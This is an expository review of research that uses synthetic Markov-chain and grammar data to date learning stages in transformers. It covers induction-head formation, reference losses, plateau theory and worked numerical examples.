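# Markov chains and formal grammars as tests of staged learning in transformers

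## Why train on data whose structure is known

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights, which training adjusts in many thousands of small steps. Progress is often uneven. A model may use one identifiable way of predicting for a long stretch of training, then switch to a better one within comparatively few steps. Each such stretch is a stage, and the step at which one stage ends and the next begins is a stage boundary. Stage detectors are procedures that propose boundaries from the loss, the weights or other training records, without information about what the model is learning.

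Checking a proposed stage boundary is hard when the training data are ordinary text. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a language model of about 3 million parameters on text and tracked its local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC estimates how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current weights, or roughly how freely the weights can shift without worsening the model's predictions. Flat spots in the LLC curve split the training run into five stages, with boundaries near steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. The team then looked for matching changes in the model. In the first stage it learned which tokens commonly follow which, in the second it learned longer common phrases, and in the third and fourth it built a copying circuit. They found nothing significant in the fifth, and *Embryology of a Language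 Model* (2025) still lists that stage's main changes as undetermined.

The boundary at step 17,000 may be a false alarm, or it may mark a real change that the measurements missed. Researchers can't tell which when the training data is text, because nobody has a list of everything there is to learn from it. The four successful matches are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model changes in many ways at once during training and a search around a given step will often find some change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective" because researchers detect transitions and match them to known events only after training.

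Hence the interest in synthetic sources, programs that generate training sequences by rules known exactly to the experimenter.

### Prediction, loss and two kinds of source

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in synthetic data, arbitrary symbols. At each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. If it gives "mat" a probability of 0.2 after "the cat sat on the", and "mat" comes next, the loss at that position is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over many positions, and training reduces it.

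A model's average loss cannot fall to zero if the source is random. Suppose that after the token *a* the source emits *b* with probability 0.9 and *c* with probability 0.1. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities still has an average loss of −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), about 0.33 nats, after each *a*. This is the entropy of the next token, and no predictor can have a lower average loss in the long run. A model that gives *b* and *c* equal probability has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and the difference of 0.37 is what it has left to learn. Nobody knows the entropy of English text, so a flat loss curve may mean that a model has finished learning or that it is stuck. For a synthetic source, the experimenter can calculate the minimum loss. The same calculation also gives intermediate values called reference losses, each of which is the lowest loss reachable by a predictor that uses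 only a stated part of the source's structure, such as how frequent each token is.

The simplest sources are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. A table with one row per token therefore describes the whole source, and the rule for *a* above would be one row. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model predicts each token from the *n* − 1 before it. With *n* = 2 this is a bigram model, in which "New" makes "York" likely. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* that a Markov chain can represent a bigram model.

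Context-free grammars add structure that may not be visible in any fixed window of neighbouring tokens. Such a grammar is a set of rules for replacing a symbol with a string of symbols, regardless of the surrounding symbols. For example, a small grammar might have the rules *sentence* → *noun-phrase verb-phrase*; *verb-phrase* → *verb noun-phrase*; *noun-phrase* → "the dog" or "the cat"; and *verb* → "chased". Applying these rules to *sentence* until only words remain can produce "the dog chased the cat". The derivation tree records which rule replaced which symbol, with *sentence* at the root, the words as leaves and the other symbols in between. The model trains only on the leaves. The symbols above them are latent, but the program that generates the sentence can store them all.

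### The induction head

Inside a transformer each position in the sequence has its own vector, the residual stream. At the start it encodes only the token at that position. The network then passes it through a series of layers, each of which reads the stream and adds something to it. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. In the notation of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a head adds to position *i* the vector

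$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position *j*, the learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head reads and how it writes the result, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention from *i* to *j*. The attention weights come from a comparison: the head computes a query from the stream at *i* and a key from the stream at each *j*, and attends where the two match. Most transformers also contain layers that process each position separately (MLP layers), which many of the small models in this field leave out.

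Depth limits what a transformer can do. With no attention layers, it can predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it learns a table of bigram statistics. With one layer, a head can bring in an earlier token, but it has to select that token by its identity. It has no good way to find "whatever came after this token last time", because each position would first need to carry information about its neighbour.

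Two layers are enough for a transformer to continue a repeated pattern of the form A B ... A, where the natural guess for the next token is B. In the sequence *k 4 m 9 k*, for example, that guess is *4*. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the residual stream at the position of *4* encodes both "4" and "preceded by k". In the second layer, an induction head at the final *k* forms a query that matches positions preceded by *k*. It therefore attends to the position of *4* and raises the probability of *4* as the next token. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a shift, because the second head computes its keys from tokens one step back, so a query for the current token matches the position just after that token's earlier occurrence.

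The circuit works whatever tokens A and B are, even random ones. This makes it easy to test for, because memorised statistics are useless on random tokens. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) take 50 random tokens, repeat them, and measure how strongly a head attends from each token in the second half to the token that followed its first occurrence. They average this over 1,000 such sequences and scale the result to lie between 0 and 1. They call it the induction score, though it is more commonly called the prefix-matching score.

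### The phase change of 2022

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which followed 34 transformers through training on text, made induction heads the standard example of staged learning. It measured in-context learning, the ability to use what came earlier in the sequence, as the difference between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at the 500th. This difference was below 0.15 nats at first, rose to roughly 0.4 in a narrow window between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply in the same window. The loss also fell visibly faster for a short period in that window, which produced a bump, the only place where the loss curve was not convex. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

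To get evidence beyond timing, the team changed the architecture so that a head could blend each token's key with the previous token's key. This replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer should be enough to form an induction head. With the change, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in deeper ones. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads also removed almost all in-context learning.

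Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the case was weaker for the larger models. They had about 15 snapshots of each over the whole of training, so two events could easily seem simultaneous. Some third development, such as the model learning to make its layers work together at all, could have produced both the heads and the improvement. Using the window to check detectors is also a problem, because the team selected it from the slope of the in-context learning score. It marks when behaviour changed and does not independently establish when the circuit formed.

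Later work has complicated the role of induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found in 12 language models that learning a task from a few examples in the prompt depends mainly on other heads, which encode the task as a vector, although many of those started out as induction heads. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked three models with about a billion active parameters and found that the induction heads present when the circuit formed overlapped by only about a third with those present at the end of training. The finding that induction heads appear early and abruptly has held up well. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) still treated the reason for their timing in models trained on text as an open question.

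### Three dates

The time at which a model learned something can mean any of three steps, which can differ by a lot: the step at which its behaviour changed, the step at which the circuit responsible was in place, or the step at which a detector reported a boundary. The first two are onset dates, meaning the first step at which a chosen quantity, such as accuracy or the prefix-matching score, meets a chosen criterion, such as a threshold. The detector has no access to either quantity.

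Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, separated behaviour from structure in BERT, a model that learns by filling in masked words. Its loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, in what looks on the curve like one event. Early in the drop, certain heads abruptly began to attend to grammatically related words. Only later did the model's scores on a test of English grammar take off. When the team penalised that attention pattern throughout training, the more complex grammatical abilities failed to develop, so the earlier event was a precondition of the later one. They dated each by the sharpest upward bend in its curve *f*, the step *t* that maximises

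$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)] .$$

The answer depends on the curve and also on the chosen distance Δ, which was 5,000 steps in the example they give.

The gap can also appear while the loss is flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to read sixteen numbers and output the sum of each adjacent pair, modulo 17. Each sum needs exactly two of the inputs, so the correct attention pattern is known before training. The share of attention on the correct positions rose markedly between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. Boosting attention to those positions during training made the model converge sooner. A detector that uses only the loss would put the boundary after this plateau, while one that follows attention could put it earlier, and each would be accurate for the quantity it measures. Similarly,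 in the text model of Hoogland and colleagues, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to a shared part of the residual stream during the second stage, before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns.

Reported boundaries also have errors. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) describes a test of standard change-detection methods on self-supervised encoders, a different kind of network. The encoders' internal representations sometimes deteriorate during training, at a point the experimenters could date. Even the best combinations of method and signal, picked with hindsight, gave an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the data) of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines. They also gave alarms in some runs without a decline.

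All three dates are only as precise as the spacing between checkpoints, the copies of the weights that researchers save during training. Xu reports induction heads at 20 billion tokens in a model called OLMoE, but that is its earliest published checkpoint, so the heads may have formed earlier. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) study Pythia, a family of models released for research on training. They found its public checkpoints too sparse between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to follow induction heads forming, so they trained a 14-million-parameter version again from scratch and saved it every 100 steps.

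### What the source supplies

Researchers who generate training data from known rules can calculate some reference values, such as the loss a particular strategy would reach, before training starts. In the Markov-chain task of Edelman and colleagues, the experimenter can write down the best predictor that only counts tokens and the best one that counts pairs, and compare the model's output with both at every checkpoint. Grammars also allow such comparisons. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), the loss in the first stage of training agreed well with a value calculated from the grammar's rules. Comparing whole output distributions is safer than comparing losses, because two different strategies can have the same average loss.

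Knowing the source also helps experimenters decide which circuit to look for. Edelman and colleagues chose weights by hand to prove that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can solve their task using a previous-token head followed by a form of induction head. Such a proof shows that a circuit is sufficient, but training may produce a different one. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), three induction circuits competed in a three-layer model trained on bigrams that hold only within one sequence, and the experimenters had to track the strengths of seven components in each of 12 runs to see which circuit won. An experimenter who tests only for the expected circuit could record "not formed" for a model that has solved the task with a different one.

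The program that generates the data also stores its hidden variables, such as the transition table behind a particular Markov chain or the latent symbols in a derivation tree. Researchers can therefore test whether the model encodes these variables at each checkpoint by training a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on the model's internal activations. With natural text, someone first has to annotate the sentences according to a theory of grammar, and the model may not use that theory's categories.

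The structure of the data does not by itself determine the step at which a model learns it. That step also depends on the learning rate, the random starting weights and the architecture. Theory can sometimes predict how it scales. For a simplified transformer, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. The step itself still has to be measured in each run. A "known date" in this literature is therefore an onset date that depends on a chosen threshold and is uncertain by at least the gap between checkpoints. Its advantage over the dates available for text is that the experimenter can fix the list of events, and the criterion for each, before looking at any detector's output.

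## Markov chains inferred from context: from token counts to the induction head

A transformer trained on a single Markov chain can store the whole transition table in its weights. Edelman and colleagues prevented this by generating each training sequence from a new chain. One sequence's table doesn't help predict the next sequence, so the model can predict well only by estimating the transition probabilities from earlier tokens in the same sequence. These in-context bigrams are the only regularities in the task, which has no global bigrams, trigger tokens, or finite set of chains to memorise.

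### The task and its predictors

With $k$ possible tokens, a chain's table is a $k \times k$ transition matrix $P$. For each sequence, the program draws every row of $P$ from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, which makes every list of $k$ probabilities equally likely. With two tokens, this means picking the first entry of each row uniformly between 0 and 1. The program then draws the first token from the chain's stationary distribution $\pi$, the long-run share of time the chain spends on each token. It draws each later token from the row of $P$ for the token before it. Edelman and colleagues mostly used two or three tokens and sequences 100 tokens long.

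A model that has learned nothing can act as a uniform predictor, giving each of the $k$ tokens probability $1/k$. A unigram predictor counts how often each token has occurred so far and ignores the order. A bigram predictor counts which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

The way the program draws its chains determines the best rule for turning those counts into probabilities. Suppose the current token has had $N$ successors so far, of which $c_j$ were token *j*. A row with entries $p_1, \dots, p_k$ produces these successors with probability $\prod_j p_j^{c_j}$. All rows were equally likely beforehand, so the plausibility of each row is now proportional to this product, and the best prediction is the average row under that weighting (the posterior mean). For two tokens, with $c$ successors equal to token 1, the average is

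$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^{c}(1-p)^{N-c}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{c}(1-p)^{N-c}\,dp}=\frac{c+1}{N+2},$$

and for $k$ tokens it is $(c_j+1)/(N+k)$. Without any observations this equals $1/k$, and as $N$ grows it approaches the plain frequency $c_j/N$. The formula leaves out the little that the first token reveals about the chain, but that hardly matters in a long context. The ideal unigram predictor has no such formula, because the stationary distribution of a random matrix has no simple form. Adding 1 to each token count is a workable approximation.

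### Two worked examples

Take a two-token chain that switches from 1 to 2 with probability 0.1 and from 2 to 1 with probability 0.3. In the long run it must switch equally often in both directions, so $0.1\,\pi_1 = 0.3\,\pi_2$, which gives π = (0.75, 0.25). Write $H(q)$ for the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$. Once the context is long enough for the counts to settle, the reference losses in nats are

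$$L_{\text{uniform}}=\ln 2=0.693,\qquad L_{\text{unigram}}=H(0.25)=0.562,$$

$$L_{\text{bigram}}=0.75\,H(0.1)+0.25\,H(0.3)=0.75\times 0.325+0.25\times 0.611=0.397 .$$

The last value is the entropy of the chain and therefore the minimum loss. A model whose loss on this chain stalls near 0.562 has probably learned only to count tokens.

In the context 1 1 2 1 1 2 1, token 1 occurs five times in seven positions, so the smoothed unigram estimate for another 1 is (5 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 0.67. The bigram predictor uses only the four tokens that followed earlier 1s. Two of them are 1 and two are 2, so its estimate is (2 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.50. The uniform predictor also gives 0.50. Because a single context may fail to separate two strategies, a comparison between a model and the predictors has to average over many contexts.

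Edelman and colleagues make that comparison with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_j p_j \ln(p_j/q_j)$, which is zero only when the distributions *p* and *q* are identical. They also report the test loss as the KL divergence from the true transition probabilities to the model's output. This subtracts the entropy that no model can remove. The reference values for the example chain would then be 0.297, 0.166 and 0. The horizontal lines in their plots are averages over many random chains.

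These values depend on the length of the context. A bigram predictor has to estimate a separate row for each token, so it needs more data than a unigram predictor before it does better. With more possible tokens, the team had to lengthen the sequences to 200 tokens before the gap between the two was wide enough to make the unigram phase visible. At 100 tokens there was still a plateau before the final drop, but they could not have attributed it to token counting. The gap between the uniform and unigram predictors closes as the number of possible tokens grows, because the stationary distribution of a random chain approaches the uniform one and knowing the token frequencies barely helps.

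### A circuit that counts pairs

Edelman and colleagues' hand-built solution shows what a two-layer transformer without MLP layers would have to learn. Each position's vector has three slots, each with room for one token's identity. At the start, only the slot for the current token is in use. The first layer contains a previous-token head, which attends purely by relative position, with a large score for the position one step back, and copies the token there into the second slot.

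In the second layer, the query comes from the current-token slot and the keys come from the previous-token slots. The head therefore attends equally to all positions whose preceding token matches the current one, and it writes the average of the tokens at those positions into the third slot, which gives the model's prediction. In the context 1 1 2 1 1 2 1, the current token is the final 1. Positions 2, 3, 5 and 6 each follow a 1, so each gets a quarter of the attention. They hold the tokens 1, 2, 1 and 2, so the output is (0.5, 0.5).

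Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head, because it averages over all earlier matches and so reproduces their frequencies. The construction is not exactly optimal, because it outputs plain frequencies, without the added 1s of the posterior mean, and because it outputs probabilities where the usual loss takes logarithms of probabilities. The team reports that linearly rescaling the output brings the loss close to the optimum.

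### The training run

The trained model had two attention layers, with one head in each, and used vectors of 16 numbers. Its test loss fell quickly to the unigram reference loss, barely improved for a long time, then fell quickly again to near the optimum.

The output distributions confirm that the model was counting tokens during the plateau. At the start, the KL divergence to the uniform predictor was close to zero. During the first drop, the model moved to the unigram predictor and stayed near it throughout the plateau. At the second drop, the divergence to the unigram predictor rose while the divergence to the bigram predictor fell. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same phases, although the timing of the second drop varied.

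Attention maps for a fixed input changed at about the same times. Attention was uniform at first, but by the end each token in the first layer attended to the one before it, and in the second layer the last token, a 2, attended to the tokens that had followed earlier 2s, as in the construction. The maps are less reliable for showing when each layer learned its part. The second layer's attention depends on the first layer's output, so its map could still look quite different from the final one when its weights were almost in their final form.

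One-layer models are a useful control. As the argument about depth predicts, they reached the unigram loss and stayed there, even when trained eight times as long, with or without MLP layers and with either absolute or relative position encodings. A stage detector should therefore find one fewer boundary in a one-layer model trained on the same data.

In the trigram version of the task, the probabilities for the next token depend on the previous two tokens, and the program draws a separate row for each pair. A transformer with three heads per layer, trained on sequences of 200 tokens, went through four stages: uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram. Models with one head per layer got no further than bigrams. In a plain-language account of the work, Edelman and colleagues add that *n* − 1 heads in the first layer are enough for *n*-grams, with one head attending to the previous token, another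 to the token two back, and so on.

### Removing the unigram signal

To test whether the unigram plateau helps or hinders learning the induction head, the team switched to doubly stochastic chains. In these chains, the columns of the transition matrix sum to 1 as well as the rows, so all tokens are equally frequent in the long run and counting them does no better than guessing uniformly. For example, a two-token chain that switches with probability 0.2 in both directions has uniform and unigram losses of 0.693 nats and a bigram loss of 0.500 nats.

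Models trained only on doubly stochastic chains of four tokens showed no unigram plateau and went through a single transition. They still formed an induction head and predicted well on the original mix of chains, which they had never seen. Similarly, when the strength of the unigram signal was varied in two-token chains, models trained with a weaker signal learned faster and had shorter plateaus.

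In a further experiment, Edelman and colleagues kept the same doubly stochastic sequences but added sequences from chains whose transition matrices have identical rows, so that the next token does not depend on the current one and unigram counting is optimal. These made up a quarter of the training set. On average over ten seeds, the induction head formed after more doubly stochastic sequences with the extra data than without it, although the final loss was slightly lower. They conclude that the unigram solution hinders learning of the induction head.

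The evidence supports them, with a reservation about the mixture, where a quarter of the sequences give the model no reason to look at pairs. In the original task, almost every sequence rewards the bigram solution, so the bias towards counting tokens should be weaker and the delay may differ in size. The simpler experiment may be more valuable for work on stage detectors, since it removes a known stage boundary while leaving the final circuit in place.

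### How one layer waits for the other

To explain the delay, Edelman and colleagues reduced the transformer to two sets of weights. One number $v_d$ for each distance *d* determines how strongly the first layer looks back by *d* positions. A matrix $W$ determines how strongly the second layer responds when the current token is *a* and the token brought forward by the first layer is *b*. At position *p*, the score for token *i* as the next token is

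$$f_{p,i}=\sum_{s\le p:\;x_s=i}\;\sum_{d\ge 0} v_d\,W_{x_p,\,x_{s-d}} .$$

Setting $v_1 = 1$ and all other $v_d$ to zero, with $W$ the identity matrix, gives the bigram counts. Setting $v_0 = 1$ and the rest to zero, with every entry of $W$ equal to 1, gives the unigram counts.

Training starts with all entries of $v$ and $W$ equal. The team calculated the first two steps of gradient descent for chains with two tokens. In the first step, the diagonal of $W$ grows about four times as much as the off-diagonal entries, so the second layer begins to respond to matches between tokens. The first layer's weights grow most at distance 0 and less at larger distances, so it does not yet favour distance 1. In the second step, looking back by one token helps the prediction because $W$ now favours matches, and $v_1$ becomes the largest entry of $v$.

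The formula shows this dependence, because if $W$ treats all tokens alike, it makes no difference which earlier token the first layer brings forward. The calculation also suggests why training passes through token counting, since a nearly uniform $W$ combined with a first layer that weights distance 0 most heavily is the unigram solution. On doubly stochastic chains, the first step lacks the strong preference for distance 0, which is consistent with the missing plateau.

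The same calculation also predicted, more surprisingly, that the first layer would come to favour all odd distances during training, although only distance 1 is useful in the final solution. For a two-token chain, let λ be 1 minus the sum of the two switching probabilities. It is positive for chains that tend to stay on a token, negative for chains that tend to alternate, and 0.6 in the example above. If the two switching probabilities are equal, the part of the gradient that helps at distance *d* is proportional to the average of $\lambda^{d+1}$ over the training chains. At odd distances the exponent is even, so the contributions from both kinds of chain add up, while at even distances they cancel. The token three steps back gives a weaker version of the same clue as the token one step back, but the token two steps back tends to match the present one in both kinds of chain, so it doesn't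 help distinguish them.

Edelman and colleagues found this alternating pattern in the full transformer's position weights shortly before the second drop in the loss. The pattern is a sign of the coming circuit, visible in the weights while the loss is still on its plateau. It is also good evidence for the simplified model, which predicted a detail that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

The model is less convincing as an explanation of the plateau's length. It has no softmax (the function that turns scores into attention weights summing to 1), and the calculation uses a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. When the team trained the simplified model, it spent little or no time at the unigram solution, although it can represent that solution. They also say the evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear in the full transformer. Their proof that two steps are enough to reach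 the bigram solution changes the data after the first step to chains whose switching probabilities are equal and close to one half. They suggest that the step sizes in this proof explain why the second phase is slow, but the main text and the appendix are inconsistent about which step needs to be larger.

### Why the loss stalls at simpler predictors

The shape of the loss landscape gives a more general explanation. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, studied *n*-gram chains of any order. They used the term "sub-*n*-grams" for predictors that use less of the history, which for a trigram source include the unigram and bigram predictors. They proved that a transformer implementing a sub-*n*-gram is at a point where the gradient of the loss is almost zero, so gradient descent moves very slowly there. In a model trained on 4-gram chains, the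 test loss plateaued at the losses of the lower-order predictors.

The proof starts from an expression for the gradient. For any weight θ,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}=\mathbb{E}\,\Big\langle\, p_\theta-p,\ \frac{\partial \log p_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big\rangle ,$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's prediction, $p$ is the true next-token distribution and the average runs over chains and sequences. The gradient is thus an average of the model's errors, each weighted by how the prediction responds to a change in θ. Suppose this response depends only on the chain and on the last few tokens. The errors then matter only through their average over all the histories that end in those tokens. If the model already makes the best prediction for that short ending, the average is zero.

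In the example chain, the unigram predictor's errors cancel on average. It always gives token 1 a probability of 0.75. After a 1, which is the current token three quarters of the time, the true probability is 0.9, so the prediction is 0.15 too low. After a 2, which is the current token a quarter of the time, the true probability is 0.3, so the prediction is 0.45 too high. Weighted by frequency, the errors are −0.1125 and +0.1125. A change to the weights that shifts the prediction by the same amount after either token therefore cannot lower the loss, even though the model is wrong at every position.

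To apply this to transformers, Varre and colleagues built an *n*-gram predictor with *n* − 1 heads in the first layer, each copying the token from a different distance, and one head in the second layer that compares whole histories. Switching off the heads for the larger distances turns it into a lower-order predictor. An inactive head writes nothing, and the second layer gives no weight to the slot where it would write. Changing only the head's output or only the second layer's weight leaves the predictions unchanged, so the gradient for each is zero. This is a stricter form of the dependence between layers that Edelman and colleagues found in their two-step calculation.

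At finite size the gradient is small but not zero. For the predictor of order *m*, it has norm

$$\|\nabla L\| = \sqrt{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,O\!\left(\|p_m-\hat p_m\|^2\right)+O\!\left(T\sqrt{c}\,e^{-c}\right),$$

where $T$ is the length of the context and $c$ is the scale of the attention weights. The first term comes from the error in estimating the true order-*m* probabilities $p_m$ by the counts $\hat p_m$ in a finite context. The second comes from attention that is not perfectly sharp. Both vanish when $T$ and $c$ grow together without limit, which is why the team calls the points near-stationary. They regard infinite context as the harder assumption to remove, since it is unclear which predictor a transformer learns from short contexts even at the end of training.

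Their experiment used trigram chains over five tokens, contexts of 32 tokens and two heads in the first layer. Both heads attended uniformly at first. On the bigram plateau, both attended to the previous token, duplicating each other. One head then shifted to the token two steps back, and the loss fell to the trigram level. The model's parameters on the bigram plateau therefore differed slightly from those in the main construction, where the spare head is off, but the team shows that duplicated heads implement the same predictor.

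This theory explains the heights of the plateaus better than their order or duration, because it describes fixed points of the loss landscape and does not follow the path of training, which has to escape each point through curvature or noise. It also allows more stopping places than the usual sequence of unigram, bigram and trigram. For example, a predictor that uses only the token two steps back can also be near-stationary. When the transition tables are uniformly random, the most recent token is no more important than the one before it, so the source does not force a model to learn about the nearer one first. An experimenter who compares a run only with the standard sequence could miss a stage in which the model uses only the earlier token.

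### A proof that training reaches the circuit

In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient-based training can produce a working circuit for chains in which each token depends on several earlier ones. In their model, the first attention layer copies tokens from a window of recent positions. A feed-forward layer then selects some of these tokens, and the second attention layer finds earlier positions where the selected tokens were the same as at the current position.

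The selection follows a criterion that balances information against rarity. In the symmetric case, where all short sequences are equally common, the feed-forward layer comes to favour the set $S$ of positions that maximises

$$\log I(S)-|S|\log k ,$$

where $I(S)$ measures how much the tokens at those positions reveal about the next one, and $k$ is again the number of possible tokens. Each additional position has to multiply the information by more than $k$ to be worth including, because longer histories recur less often and give the model fewer examples to average. The winning set can therefore be smaller than the set of tokens that really matter. The final stage of a run need not be the full *n*-gram predictor, even if training goes perfectly.

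The training schedule imposes the proof's three phases. Gradient descent first adjusts only the feed-forward layer, then only the first attention layer, and finally only a single number that sets how sharp the second layer's attention is. Each head is also initialized to give more weight to a different distance. Varre and colleagues point out that this combination eliminates the stagewise learning they want to explain. Chen and colleagues argue that similar phases should arise in ordinary training because the three parts converge at very different rates, one exponential, one polynomial and one logarithmic.

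Training all the parts together gave a messier result. The next token depended on the previous two, but the model first settled on the tokens two and three steps back. The correct pair became dominant later, and the loss then fell sharply. Even at the end, the correct pair had only about 0.6 of the total weight, with two other sets at about 0.2 each. The model's early predictor used a partly wrong set of positions and would not appear in a list of unigram, bigram and trigram predictors.

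### Stages without an induction circuit

It would be natural to conclude from these experiments that plateaus and sudden drops are a mark of two layers learning to work together. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, found them in models with one attention layer. Their source is a Markov chain of high order that stays the same for all sequences, so the model can store its rules in the weights and has nothing to infer from context. The next token depends on several groups of past positions:

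$$x_t\sim\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_{g} A_g\sum_{i\in I_g}\alpha_i\,x_{t-i}\Big).$$

Here each token is a one-hot vector, $I_g$ is the set of distances in group $g$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ average the tokens within a group. The matrix $A_g$ turns that average into scores for the next token, so a group with a larger matrix has more influence. The main experiment used three groups of four consecutive positions, covering the last twelve positions.

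By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300 one had moved to the next group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. During training, the model's output came close to that of a predictor that uses only the first group, then to that of one that uses two, before it reached the full solution. The two duplicate heads that Varre and colleagues saw on their bigram plateau fit the same pattern.

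Yüksel and colleagues traced the delay to symmetry between the heads. Heads that start identical receive identical gradients, so they can never separate. A model that started with exactly equal attention weights learned only the first group. In a simplified regression version of the task, they proved that heads whose starting weights differ by at most a small amount ε stay close for a time at least proportional to ln(1/ε). After that, one head can drift towards the next group while the others adjust to cancel the errors it makes on the way.

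The experimenter can also control the number of stages. When successive groups differed clearly in influence, the model learned them one at a time. When all three had equal influence, it learned one first, by chance, and then the other two together, in two stages instead of three. Smaller training sets also reduced the number of stages. With 600 samples, the model gave the third group hardly any weight, even after it had begun to overfit. A list of expected boundaries should therefore account for the strength of each regularity and the amount of data, as well as the structure of the source. A plateau followed by a drop is not in itself evidence that an induction head has formed.

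### Induction heads that interpolate

The constructions of Edelman and colleagues and of Varre and colleagues treat a match between histories as all or nothing. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, found that attention in trained heads varies more gradually with the degree of match. In their account, an earlier position receives attention proportional to $e^{\beta m}$, where *m* is the number of tokens in its history that match the current history and β measures the sharpness of the attention. Partial matches contribute at moderate values of β, but only complete matches count when β is very large.

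In the context 1 1 2 1 1 2 1, with a history of one token, the positions that follow a 1 have weight $e^{\beta}$ and hold two 1s and two 2s. The two remaining positions with a predecessor have weight 1 and both hold a 1. The probability of another 1 is then

$$\frac{2e^{\beta}+2}{4e^{\beta}+2}.$$

At β = 0, the predicted probability of token 1 is 0.67, its frequency in those six positions. When $e^{\beta} = 3$ it is 0.57, and for very large β it approaches the bigram value of 0.50. So the same circuit can produce a unigram prediction, a bigram prediction or anything in between. Blending the two is useful when exact matches are rare, and statisticians built similar mixtures into *n*-gram language models long before transformers.

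D'Angelo and colleagues also explain where the added 1s in the posterior mean can come from. Many models begin every sequence with a special start token. If the second layer gives this token a fixed share of attention, and the token's vector is a neutral average over all tokens, the token adds the same small amount to every count. With the right share, the output is exactly $(c_j+1)/(N+k)$.

The experiments tested both mechanisms on chains over five tokens in which the next token depends on the previous two. When the rows of transition probabilities were drawn independently, models without a start token blended partial matches, while models with one relied on the added counts. Both kinds of model came close to the optimal predictor. When rows for histories ending in the same token were similar, partial matches carried information about the next token, and the models used them even with a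 start token present. They gave more weight to matches on the most recent token than on the older one. A hand-built circuit with only two adjustable numbers did as well as the trained transformers, including a standard one with an MLP layer.

These results describe trained models and don't show how β changes during training. But they affect the last reference loss on the list, because a trained transformer can do better than plain counting of exact matches in a short context. A curve that falls below the counting loss therefore need not mark a new stage. The appropriate floor is the loss of the optimal predictor for the given distribution of chains and context length. That predictor is the posterior mean when the rows are independent, but it has no simple formula when they are related.

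## Bigram-memory tasks: dating each part of the circuit

Unlike the chains of Edelman and colleagues, ordinary text mixes patterns that hold across documents with patterns specific to one document. The letter *u* follows *q* in almost every English document, while a particular surname may follow "Alice" in only one. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated data with both kinds of pattern and trained a transformer in which each weight matrix has a single function. This let them track each part of an induction circuit separately.

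### The trigger-token task

The data source is based on a Markov chain over 65 characters, with transition probabilities estimated from a small Shakespeare corpus. A few characters act as triggers. For each new sequence, the program draws an output character for each trigger, usually uniformly from all 65 characters, and puts that output after every occurrence of the trigger. For example, if the trigger *a* has the output *b*, every *a* in that sequence is followed by *b*. After any other character, the program samples the next one from the Markov chain.

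The model can store the ordinary transitions (global bigrams) in its weights, but it has to get the trigger pairs (in-context bigrams) from the sequence. If the triggers are the same in every sequence, a predictor that uses only the current token can at best guess uniformly after a trigger, for a loss of ln 65, or 4.17 nats. A perfect induction head reduces this loss to zero from the trigger's second occurrence onwards. Nothing in the context predicts the output at the first occurrence, so the team left it out of the in-context accuracy.

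A two-layer transformer reached over 99% in-context accuracy with fixed triggers and 95% when the triggers were also drawn at random for each sequence. A one-layer model reached about 55%. That is far above the 1.5% expected from uniform guessing, so a moderately good score on this task does not prove that a model has an induction head. Part of the two-layer model's shortfall with random triggers may be unavoidable, because a repeated *th* could be either a trigger pair or ordinary English.

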